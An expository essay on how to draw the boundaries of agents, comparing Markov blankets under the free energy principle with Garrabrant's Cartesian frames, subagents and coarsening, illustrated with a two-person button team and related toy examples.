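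Julian Kiverstein and Michael Kirchhoff argue that their critics confuse realism with literalism. A map's contour lines describe a real slope even though no lines are painted on the hillside. Similarly, a Markov blanket can describe a cell's real boundary without itself being a physical object. Bruineberg and colleagues grant that this position is possible, but reply that it still needs a stable link between the model and its target. So far, they say, researchers have applied the formalism only to toy models, where the link is assumed.

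The most persuasive reply comes from the philosopher Mark Sprevak (2022), in *What realism about agents requires*. We talk about a person's mean body weight, although a mean is a property of a set of numbers and a person is not a set of numbers. To get those numbers from a person, we have to decide what to weigh, when and in which units, but nobody concludes that mean body weight is therefore a fiction. Sprevak thinks the choices behind a Markov blanket are of the same kind, because they settle what we are talking about.

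His analogy holds for blankets because the facts determine the answer once the choices are made. Given the variables and the internal states, the system's behaviour determines how much information leaks past a proposed blanket, and the Ising networks show that this can be more than one would hope. Blankets can therefore be objective without being unique. Some free energy theorists have claimed more than this. Ramstead, Kirchhoff and others wrote in 2019 that they were "letting the biological systems carve out their own boundaries". On Sprevak's account, the biologist has to decide what kind of boundary to look for before facts about the organism can determine where it lies.

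Dengsø, Robertson and Constant (2022) suspect that treating blankets as mere tools would also leave some problems unsolved. They suggest starting from a view of living systems as processes.

### Too many candidates

The complaints that blankets are too rare and too common concern different tests. Independence is hard to achieve, as the Lorenz and Ising models show, but the recipe of parents, children and co-parents gives a blanket for any set of nodes. For example, the button and Bob form a joint blanket for Alice and the lamp, although nobody would call that pair an agent.

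In an earlier draft of their critique, Bruineberg and colleagues noted that Ramstead and others (2019) write of "placing" a blanket around the human species, inside larger blankets that extend into the universe. Bruineberg and colleagues argued that if researchers can place a blanket wherever they like, they can't use its position to determine where one thing ends and another begins. A fifth of a cell can have a blanket, just like a whole cell.

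Kirchhoff and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They discuss two pendulum clocks hanging from one beam. Each clock affects the other only through the beam, whose movements act as a blanket, and the pendulums gradually synchronize. Under the free energy principle, each pendulum can be described as if it infers what the other is doing. Kirchhoff and colleagues call this "mere" active inference. A pendulum's next movement depends on its present state and the push it gets from the beam, and it has no alternatives to weigh.

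They count a system as autonomous only if it performs "adaptive" active inference, which means selecting among actions by the free energy it expects from each. This requires a generative model with temporal depth, one that predicts the later consequences of different actions. Alice has such a model if she can work out that pressing now will light the lamp and that waiting will leave it to Bob.

The distinction settles the cases of the pendulums and the lamp, but not whether Alice or the team is the agent. Suppose she and Bob meet every evening to compare possible rotas for the next day and adopt the one that should cause the fewest surprises. Alice still plans her own day, but now the pair plans as well, and a company with a budget committee would be a third planner. Kirchhoff and colleagues would accept this, because they want autonomous systems to contain other autonomous systems. But singling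 out one level as *the* agent requires a further rule besides adaptive inference.

It is also somewhat unclear what "temporal depth" excludes. Physicists can derive a pendulum's swing by considering every path it might take between two moments and finding one that makes a quantity called the action stationary. This description compares whole futures, yet the pendulum does not plan. To exclude it, Kirchhoff and colleagues must require that something inside a system represents the possible outcomes and affects what the system does, not just that we can describe the system as if it considered alternatives. That requirement is sensible, but it concerns the mechanism inside the blanket, so we can't check it by looking for conditional independence.

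The philosopher Jakob Hohwy has suggested a rule that might identify the agent, which is to choose the system that minimises the most free energy. Bruineberg and colleagues object that far too many things minimise free energy. Researchers have applied the formalism to the Earth's climate, to enzyme reactions and to the Watt governor, a pair of spinning weights that regulates a steam engine. Amounts of free energy are also difficult to compare, because a cell's free energy concerns the states of its membrane, while a company's might concern orders and invoices. For continuous quantities, surprise depends on the units of measurement, so recording the company's accounts in pence instead of pounds could change whether the company or the cell ranks higher.

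Sprevak thinks it is misguided to search for the one blanket that is the agent. Cells, brain regions, people, groups and nations can all be agents, depending on what we are studying. They sit inside one another, and their boundaries may also cut across each other. We should ask what sort of agent we mean before asking where it ends. Someone who studies how cells survive will care about different kinds of stability from someone who studies how nations negotiate, so we shouldn't expect a theory of agency to give both of them the same boundary.

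Sprevak's answer is a good one to the charge that nested blankets are a problem in themselves, because an account of agents made of agents should allow more than one agent. For Alice, Bob and their manager, all three counts can be correct, each for its own purpose. But a team that never meets or plans still has a blanket, and the mathematics doesn't determine whether "team" names a kind of agent worth having. The theory needs some other way to decide that.

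### Blankets around processes

*A Matter of Time* proposes that organisms are distinctive because they rebuild the parts and constraints that keep them going. It grants that pendulums, power grids, candles and organisms may all have steady-state descriptions of the kind the free energy principle uses. In an organism, though, an enzyme speeds up a reaction, wears out, and is replaced by processes that depend on that same reaction. A thermostat also returns to a preferred state, but people made it and chose the temperature.

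The theory distinguishes four properties that people often conflate when discussing agency. A system is autonomous if it regenerates its own constraints while exchanging matter with its surroundings. It is goal-directed if its activity tends to keep it viable. It is an agent if it also produces expectations of the future that change how it deals with its environment. It is open-ended if it can also change the range of futures available to it, for example by developing new ways to sense and act. Not every system acquires these properties in the same order.

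This account applies Markov blankets as modelling tools once the organisation is known. Because different processes work at different speeds and share components, their blankets can overlap. For example, the same receptor could be an internal state of the process that makes and repairs it and a sensory state of the process that steers the cell towards food. Friston's partition would allow the receptor to be only one of these.

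Overlapping blankets fit biology better than strictly nested ones, but Friston's recursion cannot run on them without new rules. The organism also lacks a single set of internal states to carry its "beliefs" about the world. Each process has its own inside and outside, and therefore its own free energy, and lowering one process's free energy may not lower the others'. For example, a cell that uses energy to repair its receptors may have less left for swimming.

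The proposal also gives up a fixed probability distribution. *A Matter of Time* uses a network to describe an organism, and the network's joint distribution depends on the organism's context, material and past interactions. The conditional independence that defines a blanket can therefore appear and disappear as the organism develops. This makes it easier to account for memory, but it removes the stable long-run frequencies that the free energy principle relies on.

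We can also judge whether a candidate is an agent without counting blankets, by asking whether it maintains itself and anticipates events. Alice's body regenerates its own parts, and she anticipates what the button will do. The two-person team anticipates too, if it holds its evening meetings, but it depends on a manager who hired its members, pays them and could dissolve it at any time. By this standard, the team's claim to be an agent in its own right is weak, however well the button screens it from the lamp. A family firm that trains its own successors and lives on its own earnings would have a better claim, although its members can quit, which the cells of a body rarely do.

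## How one Cartesian frame can be a subagent of another

Cartesian frames describe agents by their options, so whether Alice is part of the team depends on how her choice affects the team's. The team's only choice is whether anyone presses the button, and Alice's and Bob's choices together determine that. Scott Garrabrant generalises from cases like this, defining one agent as a subagent of another if it plays a game whose outcome is what the other agent does. The game may have other players, as Alice's does, and its outcomes may include only some of the larger agent's options.

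### The game inside the team

Alice's game has the same form as a frame, except that its entries are options of the team instead of worlds:

| Alice's game | Bob presses | Bob refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Alice presses | at least one presses | at least one presses |
| Alice refrains | at least one presses | neither presses |

If we replace each entry with the world it leads to in the team's frame, we get Alice's frame.

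In general, let C be a frame with agent options A and environment options E, where a and e produce the world a · e. Let D be a frame with agent options B and environment options F, where b and f produce the world b ⋆ f. A game M for C's agent consists of the options A, a set T of things its teammates can do, and a rule that assigns an option M(a, t) in B to each pair (a, t). Plugging the game into D gives a frame with agent options A and environment options T × F, where a and (t, f) produce the world M(a, t) ⋆ f. C is a subagent of D if this frame is equivalent to C for some game M.

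Garrabrant and colleagues call this the currying definition, after a technique in logic for handling a function of several arguments in stages. Under this definition, the smaller agent's environment has two layers. For a footballer, T is the rest of the team, and F is whatever the whole team faces, such as the opponents and the referee.

The currying definition is easy to picture but awkward to apply, because someone has to come up with M. A second definition compares the two matrices directly. It uses what Rohin Shah, who summarised the theory in his *Alignment Newsletter*, calls interfaces (Garrabrant's term is "morphisms"). An interface from C to D is a pair of functions. The first, g, sends each option of C's agent to an option of D's agent. The second, h, runs backwards and sends each option of D's environment to an option of C's environment. For every a and f they must satisfy

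a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f.

C's agent can then stand in for D's, because translating the agent's option leads to the same world as translating the environment's option. C is a subagent of D if, for every column e of C, there is an interface from C to D with h(f) = e for some column f of D. This is called the covering definition because the interfaces must jointly cover all of C's columns.

Alice has two interfaces to the team. The team's environment has only one option, so h sends it either to "Bob refrains" or to "Bob presses". In the first case, g sends "press" to "at least one presses" and "refrain" to "neither presses". In the second, the button goes down whatever Alice does, so g sends both of her options to "at least one presses". Together, the interfaces cover both of her columns, so she is a subagent of the team. There is one interface for each of Bob's choices, although Bob doesn't appear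 in the team's cleaned-up matrix.

The same trick proves that the two definitions are equivalent. Suppose the interfaces cover C's columns. Let T be the set of all interfaces from C to D, and let the game's entry for a and (g, h) be g(a). Plugging this game into D gives a column for each (g, h) and f, with entries g(a) ⋆ f. These equal a · h(f), so the column is a copy of C's column h(f). Every column of C appears at least once and no others appear, so deleting the duplicates leaves C. Conversely, each column t of a game M gives an interface, in which g sends a to M(a, t) and h sends f to the pair (t, f). Together, these interfaces reach every column of the frame made by plugging M into D. A short further argument extends this to frames that are equivalent but not identical to that one.

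The covering definition allows different interfaces to reach different columns. In an appendix, Garrabrant and colleagues describe it as requiring a single interface that reaches every column, which is too strict. The team has only one column, and a single interface can send it to only one of Alice's two, so Alice would not count as a subagent of her team.

It follows from the definition that subagency is transitive. If a personal assistant is a subagent of the sales department and the department is a subagent of the corporation, then the assistant is a subagent of the corporation. It also follows that the larger agent can ensure whatever a subagent can, provided that the subagent's environment has at least one option. If every world in row a of C has some property, then under any interface every entry in D's row g(a) has it too, because those entries all come from row a. Alice can ensure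 that the button goes down, so the team can too. The converse fails because the team can also keep the button up and Alice can't.

### Fewer options, or a share in them

The word "subagent" covers two relationships that people would normally distinguish. A footballer is a subagent of the team, and a person who has made a commitment is a subagent of the person they were before making it.

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate commitment with a driver who is choosing a route. The entries show how much she likes each outcome:

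| The driver | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside road | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Country road | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If she commits to avoiding the country road, she loses the last row, and the outcome value she can guarantee falls from 6 to 5. In general, an additive subagent faces the same environment as the larger agent and has a subset of its options, up to equivalence. The matrices don't show why the last row is missing. Garrabrant and colleagues first use the two-row frame for the driver before she discovers the country road, and later for her commitment to avoid it.

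A multiplicative subagent is a member of a team. Take three sets X, Y and Z, and a function p that assigns a world to each combination (x, y, z). The team's frame has agent options X × Y and environment options Z. The member's frame has agent options X and environment options Y × Z. Both frames contain the same worlds and differ only in whether Y belongs to the agent or the environment.

For the button that can jam, X is Alice's choice, Y is Bob's, and Z is whether the button works. The team has four rows and two columns. Externalising Bob, or moving him into the environment, gives Alice two rows and four columns:

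| Alice with a faulty button | Bob presses, button works | Bob refrains, button works | Bob presses, button jams | Bob refrains, button jams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice presses | down | down | jammed | jammed |
| Alice refrains | down | up | jammed | jammed |

The last two columns are identical, so we can remove one. Whatever Alice does, the outcome is the same whether Bob presses a jammed button or leaves it alone.

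The names come from arithmetic. In his 2020 post *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant imagines an AI supervisor that can take over the decisions of a mining robot and a drilling robot. Suppose the mining robot has three options and the drilling robot has four. A supervisor that runs both robots at once has 3 × 4 = 12 options, while one that can take over either robot but not both has 3 + 4 = 7.

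We can also tell the two kinds apart by the game M. For an additive subagent, M needs only one column, because nobody else helps choose what the larger agent does. For a multiplicative subagent, every option of the larger agent must appear somewhere in M. Alice's game has two columns and contains both of the team's options, so she is a multiplicative subagent. She isn't an additive one, because her frame has two distinct columns and the team's has only one.

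Teams can share a member, which Friston's recursion does not allow. Let X be the choices of the accountant who works mornings in sales and afternoons in finance, Y₁ the choices of the other sales staff, and Y₂ the choices of the other finance staff. The sales department has options X × Y₁, the finance department has options X × Y₂, and the accountant is a multiplicative subagent of both. But the frames don't determine which department prevails if they want the accountant to do different things.

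### Moving the border

Committing and externalising are operations on a frame that produce a subagent. Shah explains them with an example in which Alice decides whether to cook dinner or eat out, and then picks a recipe or a restaurant. If she knows how to make curry and soup, and the restaurants nearby serve pizza and noodles, she has four options.

If Alice commits to eating out, she keeps only pizza and noodles. If we instead externalise the choice between cooking and eating out, something else makes that decision and the remaining agent has to be ready for either:

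| Alice carrying out a plan | Plan: cook | Plan: eat out |
|---|---|---|
| Curry or pizza | curry | pizza |
| Curry or noodles | curry | noodles |
| Soup or pizza | soup | pizza |
| Soup or noodles | soup | noodles |

In general, we sort the agent's options into groups. The environment then picks the group, and the new agent's options are the policies that pick one option from each group. We could also externalise the other half of the decision, leaving a planner that chooses only between cooking and eating out while the environment fills in the details. The planner and the agent in the table are both multiplicative subagents of Alice, and they form a team whose options are hers. So the formalism can represent one mind either as a team or as a choice between two additive subagents, one that only cooks and one that only eats out.

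Internalising moves a choice from the environment to the agent. If we internalise the plan in the table above, the agent picks both a row and a column, which gives eight combinations. Deleting the duplicates leaves Alice's original four options. Externalising and internalising don't always undo each other. Alice's environment already determines whether it rains, so externalising the rain changes nothing, but internalising it, as Shah points out, produces an "agent" that controls the weather.

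The fourth operation, assuming, deletes columns. If the team assumes that the faulty button works, the "jams" column disappears and the team controls the button again.

Swapping the roles of agent and environment turns committing into assuming and externalising into internalising. Garrabrant uses the same swap, which transposes the frame, to define sub-environments. C is a sub-environment of D if the transpose of D is a subagent of the transpose of C. Note that the order of C and D reverses. The team with the faulty button is therefore an additive sub-environment of the team that assumes the button works, because an environment in which the button can only work is a committed version of one in which it can also jam.

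A frame is a multiplicative subagent of another if and only if it is both a subagent and a sub-environment of it. One direction follows from the sets X, Y and Z. Transposing a frame swaps its agent and environment. The team's transposed frame has agent options Z and faces X × Y, while the member's has agent options Y × Z and faces X, so Z is now a member of the team Y × Z. In the faulty-button example, Bob still changes sides between the two frames, but his teammate is now the button's condition, and the two of them face Alice.

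For the other half, suppose C is both a subagent and a sub-environment of D. Let X be C's agent options, let Z be D's environment options, and let Y be the set of interfaces from C to D. We assign the world a · h(f), which equals g(a) ⋆ f, to each choice of a in X, (g, h) in Y and f in Z. If we group Y with the environment, each column is a copy of some column h(f) of C, and all of C's columns occur because C is a subagent. If we group Y with the agent, each row is a copy of some row g(a) of D, and all of D's rows occur because C is a sub-environment. The three sets therefore reproduce both frames, as the definition of a multiplicative subagent requires.

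The committed driver fails the second condition. To be a sub-environment of her earlier self, she would need an interface that sends one of her options to the country road. But the country road always leads to an outcome worth 6, and her frame no longer contains any outcome worth 6.

### Commit first, then join the team

Some subagents are neither purely additive nor purely multiplicative. In Garrabrant's example, a group of children that includes Alice is deciding whether to play baseball or football against another group. They choose football. Alice has different options and a different environment when she plays football than when she plays baseball, so Alice the footballer needs her own frame. She is a subagent of the undecided group, but not a multiplicative one, because nothing she and her teammates can do on the football pitch amounts to playing baseball. She isn't an additive one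 either, because her teammates also affect what the group does.

Alice is a multiplicative subagent of the group that has chosen football, which is an additive subagent of the undecided group. Such an intermediate frame exists for every subagent. By the first decomposition theorem, C is a subagent of D if and only if C is a multiplicative subagent of some additive subagent of D.

To prove this, suppose C is a subagent of D. Then there is a game M whose entries are options of D. Deleting every row of D that never appears in M leaves an additive subagent of D, because this only removes options. C is still a subagent of this reduced frame through M, and the entries of M now include every remaining option, so C is a multiplicative subagent of the reduced frame. The converse follows from transitivity, because additive and multiplicative subagents are both subagents.

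Garrabrant argues that membership and commitment should be thought of primarily as one concept, and cites the simplicity of the general definition as partial support. The theorem could just as well support the opposite view, because if every subagent is a member of a committed whole, "subagent" looks like a compound of two simpler ideas. Garrabrant also acknowledges that the intermediate frame will be less natural in some cases than it is for the children. The distinction matters in practice, since someone who wants to know why Alice can't play baseball this afternoon needs to know whether her teammates are preventing it or the whole group has already ruled it out.

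There is an interface from C to D if and only if some assumption about C's environment and some commitment by D's agent lead to equivalent frames. Alice, for example, has two interfaces to the team. If she assumes that Bob presses, the button goes down whatever she does, so her frame is equivalent to that of a team that has committed to pressing. If she assumes that Bob refrains, she can choose between the same two outcomes as a team that has made no commitment.

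### When the whole is a subagent of the part

If C and D are subagents of each other, one might expect them to be equivalent, just as two sets that contain each other are identical. Garrabrant gives a counterexample. Alice and Bob have to choose between cake and pie, and Alice is the leader. She can pick either dessert herself or leave the decision to Bob:

| Alice as leader | Bob would pick cake | Bob would pick pie |
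|---|---|---|
| Choose cake | cake | cake |
| Choose pie | pie | pie |
| Let Bob decide | cake | pie |

The team's frame has a single column and two rows, "cake" and "pie". Alice is a multiplicative subagent of the team, with Bob in her environment. But she can also commit to not delegating, which deletes her third row. Bob's preference then makes no difference, so the two columns are duplicates, and removing one leaves the team's frame. The team is therefore an additive subagent of Alice. The two frames are not equivalent, because Alice's original matrix has no duplicate rows or columns to remove.

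In the dessert example, the team can be a subagent of Alice without Bob being part of her, because the team's frame represents only that someone can choose freely between cake and pie, and Alice can do that alone. A larger agent can ensure whatever its subagents can, so mutual subagents like Alice and the team can ensure exactly the same things, as long as their environments aren't empty. In the button example, the team can ensure something that Alice can't, so it is not a subagent of Alice.

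In the dessert example, the team is not a subagent of Bob. His two options are "cake if asked" and "pie if asked", but he can't ensure either dessert because Alice may decide without him. Alice, the leader, and the team are subagents of each other, while Bob, the follower, is only a subagent of the team. This difference is a reasonable formal indication of who is in charge.

An organisation chart based on subagency should still keep additive and multiplicative subagents separate. Alice is only a multiplicative subagent of the team, and the team is only an additive subagent of Alice. The loop, in which each is part of the other, appears only if we call both relations "part of".

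Garrabrant compares Alice's third option to a mixed strategy in game theory, where a player lets a random device choose between two actions. Here Bob plays the role of the device. Garrabrant conjectures that two agents in finite frames are mutual subagents if and only if adding and deleting options of roughly this sort can turn one into the other. He gives a pair of infinite frames for which this is false, and he has no simple description of when mutual subagency occurs.

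### Too many parts and too many agents

Whether the definition keeps the lamp out of the team depends on how we describe the lamp.

Suppose that the worlds record both the button and the lamp, and that we treat the wiring as something with options:

| The wiring | Someone presses | Nobody presses |
|---|---|---|
| Conducts | down, lit | up, dark |
| Fails | down, dark | up, dark |

To be a subagent of the team, the wiring would need an interface that covers its first column. That would require the team to be able to choose between "down, lit" and "down, dark" while the wiring stayed the same. It can't, because with working wiring the lamp lights whenever the button goes down, and with failed wiring it never lights. So the wiring isn't a subagent of the team. In general, each column of the part may contain only worlds that the whole can choose among while the whole's environment stays fixed.

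But we could also describe the lamp as having a single option, which is to do nothing of its own accord. This puts it in the position of the bystander, which is a multiplicative subagent of the team. Its frame has one row, and everything that Alice, Bob and the wiring do belongs to its environment. Since the lamp has no influence of its own, it has none that the team lacks. By the same reasoning, every team has any number of idle members, including unrelated objects such as the moon.

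An even emptier case is the frame with one agent option and no environment options, which is a subagent of every frame because it has no columns to cover. At the other extreme is the frame whose agent picks which world is actual. Its environment has one option, and that one column contains all the worlds, so every frame is a subagent of it. Such cases are common in mathematics (the empty set is a subset of every set), and they would be harmless if they occurred only at the extremes.

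However, if the only worlds are "down" and "up", the button team is a universal superagent, since it can choose between them. Every frame over these two worlds is then a subagent of the team. Even a cat that sometimes steps on the button is a subagent, because its frame has the same matrix as Alice's. If the worlds record who pressed, and the cat belongs to the team's environment, the cat is no longer a subagent, because it can affect the world in a way that Alice and Bob can't. Shah notes that Alice's and Bob's frames alone don't show whether a third person could also press the button, so recovering the team from its members also requires a more detailed description.

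All of this assumes that the things we are comparing are agents to begin with, and frames provide no test for that. Shah makes the point with the Earth's atmosphere, which "chooses" whether to trap sunlight while the ice sheets in its environment melt or stay frozen:

| The atmosphere | Ice melts | Ice stays |
|---|---|---|
| Traps sunlight | hot | neutral |
| Lets it escape | neutral | cool |

The atmosphere example is a valid Cartesian frame. The atmosphere can ensure that the world is at least neutral and prevent it from being hot. Shah chose the example because it is unnatural, and he says nobody should model the atmosphere as an agent. The free energy principle has the same problem with the climate. But Friston's recursion at least starts from a system's dynamics and returns a list of particles, whereas someone has to supply a frame's options before the mathematics can begin. Shah therefore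 warns readers not to expect frames to provide a method for finding agents inside a neural network.

Requiring an agent to control some property of the world, as well as to have a frame, doesn't reliably separate agents from other things. The requirement excludes the atmosphere, which controls nothing because both of its rows contain "neutral". But it also excludes Alice, who controls nothing in her button frame and is an agent if anyone is. The button would meet the requirement if its options were "go down" and "stick" and its environment contained nothing else. Demanding more control would only favour whatever has the emptiest environment, and whoever writes down the frame decides how much the environment contains. The reason for treating Alice, but not the button, as choosing has to come from what we know about people and buttons.

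## What survives a change in the level of description

Whether one agent is part of another can depend on how detailed the description is, as the example of the cat on the button shows. This is a practical problem for agents made of agents, because people tend to describe the whole in less detail than its parts. For example, a company's board talks about quarterly sales, while a clerk in the sales department talks about Tuesday's phone calls.

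### Coarsening a frame

Garrabrant represents a change of level by a map p that sends each detailed world to a coarse one. Several detailed worlds can go to the same coarse world, and every coarse world has at least one detailed version. To coarsen a frame C, we apply p to every entry of its matrix. The result, written p°(C), has the same rows and columns as C. Here is what p does to Alice's frame if we stop recording who pressed:

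| Alice's frame | Bob presses | Bob refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Alice presses | both → down | Alice only → down |
| Alice refrains | Bob only → down | nobody → up |

Duplicate rows and columns remain duplicates when p is applied to their entries, so equivalent frames remain equivalent. Frames that were not equivalent can also become equivalent. In the detailed description, the first row of Alice's matrix is "both" and "Alice only", while the first row of Bob's is "both" and "Bob only". In the coarse description, their matrices are identical.

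What an agent can ensure also carries over. If the team can ensure "Alice only", then after coarsening it can ensure "down". If the coarse worlds can still express a property, an agent can ensure or control it after coarsening exactly when it could before.

### An AI that runs hot

Observation is less stable. In Garrabrant's example, an AI receives a number and has to say whether it is prime. It can answer without looking at the number, or it can work out the answer, which makes it run hot. The worlds record whether the number was prime, whether the answer was right, and the AI's temperature:

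| The AI | The number is prime | The number is not prime |
|---|---|---|
| Work it out and answer correctly | right, hot | right, hot |
| Work it out and answer wrongly | wrong, hot | wrong, hot |
| Always say "prime", stay cool | right, cool | wrong, cool |
| Always say "not prime", stay cool | wrong, cool | right, cool |
| Always say "prime", run hot | right, hot | wrong, hot |
| Always say "not prime", run hot | wrong, hot | right, hot |

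To observe whether the number is prime, the AI would need an option that acts like the third row when it is and like the fourth row when it isn't. That option would be right and cool in both columns, and the AI doesn't have it. But if we stop recording temperature, the last two rows duplicate the two above them. The remaining four rows give every combination of right and wrong answers, so the AI now observes whether the number is prime.

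Garrabrant explains that a conditional policy counts only if, in each case, its result is indistinguishable from that of an agent that was always going to act that way. An AI that works out that a number is prime differs internally from one that says "prime" regardless. Whether that difference counts depends on whether the description of the worlds includes it.

An agent that observes a property in the detailed description also observes it in the coarse description, provided the coarse worlds can still express that property.

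Oddly, the definition lets the AI gain an observation by losing options. If it gives up its two cool options, the four hot ones cover every combination, so it observes whether the number is prime even when the worlds record temperature. It has learned nothing new about numbers, but it no longer has a cool option that its conditional policies would have to match. Most real agents are like the original AI, because finding things out takes time or energy that they could have saved. A company that commissions a survey of its customers can act on the results, but if the worlds record its bank balance, it does not observe demand in Garrabrant's sense.

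### Parts remain parts

If Alice is a subagent of the team in the detailed description, she is still one after coarsening. The derivation here uses only Garrabrant's definitions, but it is not his. C is a subagent of D if plugging some game M into D gives a frame, written D°(M), that is equivalent to C.

1. C is equivalent to D°(M), because C is a subagent of D.
2. So p°(C) is equivalent to p°(D°(M)), because coarsening preserves equivalence.
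3. p°(D°(M)) is the same frame as (p°D)°(M), because both have the entry p(M(a, t) ⋆ f) in row a and column (t, f).

So p°(C) is equivalent to (p°D)°(M), which makes it a subagent of p°(D). The third line holds because the entries of M are options of the larger agent, not worlds, so p doesn't change them. Alice's game describes how her choice and Bob's determine what the team does, and this stays the same however little we record about the results. Since the same M works at both levels, additive subagents remain additive and multiplicative subagents remain multiplicative.

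The converse fails. If p sends every world to a single coarse world, any frame with at least one row and one column becomes a matrix whose entries are all the same. All such frames are then equivalent, so each is a subagent of every other, even if it was not one before p was applied.

A less drastic map can also create false members. When the worlds record both the button and the lamp, the lamp's wiring is not a subagent of the team. If we record only the lamp, it is lit when someone presses the button and the wiring conducts, and dark otherwise. Swapping the team and the wiring doesn't change this rule, so their frames have the same matrix and each is a subagent of the other. We then can't tell from the frames which is the team and which is the wiring.

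Coarsening can therefore add subagents but never remove them. For example, a personal assistant who is part of the sales department and the corporation, but not of the finance department, will always remain part of sales and the corporation after coarsening, but may also appear to be part of finance. So if a coarse description shows that the assistant is not a subagent of finance, no further detail will change that, but if it shows that the assistant is one, more detail could overturn the result.

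A commitment can also disappear when the description becomes less detailed. An AI that promises never to run hot unless it is working something out gives up the last two rows of its table. This makes it a smaller agent in the detailed description, but it is equivalent to its earlier self once we ignore temperature.

### Details do not come back

Garrabrant also defines a way to go from coarse worlds to detailed ones, in which the environment fills in the missing detail. We pair each of the environment's options with every rule that picks one detailed version of each coarse world. For the button, "down" has three detailed versions and "up" has one, so there are three such rules, and Alice's two columns become six. One column pairs "Bob presses" with the rule that turns "down" into "Alice only", so its world is "Alice only" even if Alice refrains.

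Coarsening this refined frame and deleting the duplicate columns gives back Alice's coarse frame. But the refined frame differs from her original detailed one, in which the environment could not determine whether she had pressed. The construction allows for any detail that might be true, but it does not establish which one is.

The loss is more serious when we try to work out what a team can do from what its members can do. In *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant builds a team's frame from its members' frames alone. The team's options are all pairs (a, b), where a is one of Alice's options and b is one of Bob's. Each column of the team's frame is a pair of functions, g and h. The function h maps each of Bob's options to the column of Alice's frame it amounts to, and g maps each of Alice's options to the column of Bob's frame it amounts to. For every a and b, row a and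 column h(b) of Alice's frame must give the same world as row b and column g(a) of Bob's.

If the worlds record who pressed, this recovers the team exactly. Each of Alice's rows has exactly one world in common with each of Bob's rows. Their "press" rows, for example, share only the world "both". This fully determines the translations, so the team gets one column with four different entries. Coarsening that frame and deleting duplicates gives the team's choice between "down" and "up".

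If the worlds record only "down" and "up", the translations still have to agree that the button goes down whenever Alice or Bob presses. When neither presses, they can agree on "up", but they can also agree on "down". So the rebuilt team has two columns:

| Team rebuilt from the coarse frames | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| At least one presses | down | down |
| Neither presses | up | down |

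The second column would make sense if a third person could also press the button. Alice and Bob's real team controls the button, but the rebuilt team cannot keep it unpressed. The rebuilt team has the same matrix as Alice alone, so by this calculation she gains nothing by teaming up with Bob.

A better construction could not solve the problem, because the members' coarse frames do not determine what the members can control together. Garrabrant demonstrates this with Jack, Kate and Luke, who vote on whether to have a party. Under one system, the majority wins. Under the other, a coin toss decides whether the majority wins or one of the three becomes dictator. If the worlds record only whether the party happens, Jack's frame after clean-up is the same under both systems: in some circumstances the party happens whatever he does, in others it doesn't, and in others his vote decides. Kate's frame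 is the same as Jack's. But under majority rule, Jack and Kate together can guarantee the party or prevent it, while under the other system they cannot, because Luke may become dictator.

Garrabrant later allowed the analyst to delete columns from the rebuilt team, as long as the members' own frames can still be recovered from the remaining columns. For the button, this leaves two candidates, the real team and the team with a possible third presser. Choosing between them still requires knowing who has access to the button.

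### A blanket can lose the wrong detail

Coarsening can destroy a Markov blanket outright. Let a blanket consist of one variable B, which is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3. The inside and the outside each copy B's parity, so both are 1 if B is odd and 0 if it is even. How much the inside and outside still tell us about each other depends on what we know about B:

| What we know about the blanket | Conditional mutual information |
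|---|---|
| Its exact value | 0 bits |
| Whether it is odd | 0 bits |
| Whether it is at least 2 | 1 bit |

If we know B exactly, we know both the inside and the outside, so we learn nothing more about one by looking at the other. If we know only that B is at least 2, it could be 2 or 3, and the inside is equally likely to be 0 or 1. We can then find out which by looking at the outside. The inside and outside still share 1 bit, as they do when we know nothing about B, so this description is no better than having no blanket. Both coarse descriptions keep half of the information in B, but only one keeps the half that connects the inside to the outside.

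Ignoring detail in a blanket can also make a leak disappear. Alice's and Bob's coin tosses are independent, but they share about 0.19 bits of information once we know whether the button is down. So we can't tell whether a coarser blanket leaks more or less without knowing which details it leaves out.

### Which details are safe to drop

Detail about the inside and the outside is safe to ignore. If F is any summary of the inside and G is any summary of the outside, then

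I(inside; outside | B) ≥ I(F(inside); G(outside) | B),

where I stands for conditional mutual information. A summary can't contain information that was absent from what it summarises, so a perfect blanket remains perfect. The summaries have to be separate, however. A variable that mixes the inside with the outside has no such guarantee.

Pearson uses this inequality in his study of chemical spots that grow, divide and die in a simulated reaction. He summarises the inside of a spot by the average concentration of one chemical in its core, and the outside by the average in a ring around it. Any leak between these two averages must also exist between the full interior and exterior, as long as the positions of the core and ring do not depend on the concentrations.

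The inequality doesn't guarantee that a given choice of blanket will work, and Pearson's results show how much that choice matters. When he fixed nothing about the boundary, the two averages shared about 0.11 bits. Fixing the concentrations at the boundary lowered this to 0.09 bits, but fixing the flow of chemicals across it raised it to 0.19 bits. The flow depends on the difference between the concentrations on either side, just as the button depends on both Alice and Bob.

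Each of these candidate blankets reduces a whole boundary to two numbers, so their failure does not show that the boundary in full detail would fail. Pearson found that a band of the surrounding chemicals, about as thick as a spot's radius, does screen the spot from everything beyond it, although he points out that the same would be true in any field with short-range influences.

Detail in the blanket is safe to drop if it makes no difference to predictions about one of the two sides. Suppose a coarse version B′ predicts the inside as well as B does. Since B is a blanket, learning about the outside doesn't improve the prediction either:

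p(inside | outside, B) = p(inside | B) = p(inside | B′).

So once someone knows B′, the outside tells them nothing more about the inside, which means B′ is also a blanket. Parity passes this test, but "at least 2" does not. The test is sufficient but not necessary, as the button shows. It is also hard to apply to an animal or a company, because we need to know how the detailed blanket affects one side before we can choose which details to ignore.

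### What Friston's reduction has to assume

Friston's recursion replaces a particle's blanket states with their slow modes, so it coarsens the blanket itself. It drops the details that fade quickly, whether or not the inside and the outside share them.

First, he needs to be able to predict the coarse description's future from the coarse description alone. His equation, which has the same form at every level, makes each state's next change depend only on the present states and memoryless noise. A coarse description doesn't generally inherit this property. In an example from Lynch (2023), in *Coarse graining via adjoint functors*, a light is on if four coins all show the same side, and off otherwise. At every step someone turns over the first coin. The coins' present arrangement determines their next one, but someone who sees only the light can't always predict what it will do. A light that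 is on will go off, but one that is off may come on or stay off, because two of the 14 arrangements that keep it off are one turn of the first coin away from four matching coins. Knowing whether the light was on at the previous step is enough to tell which will happen, so the light's behaviour depends on its past as well as its present.

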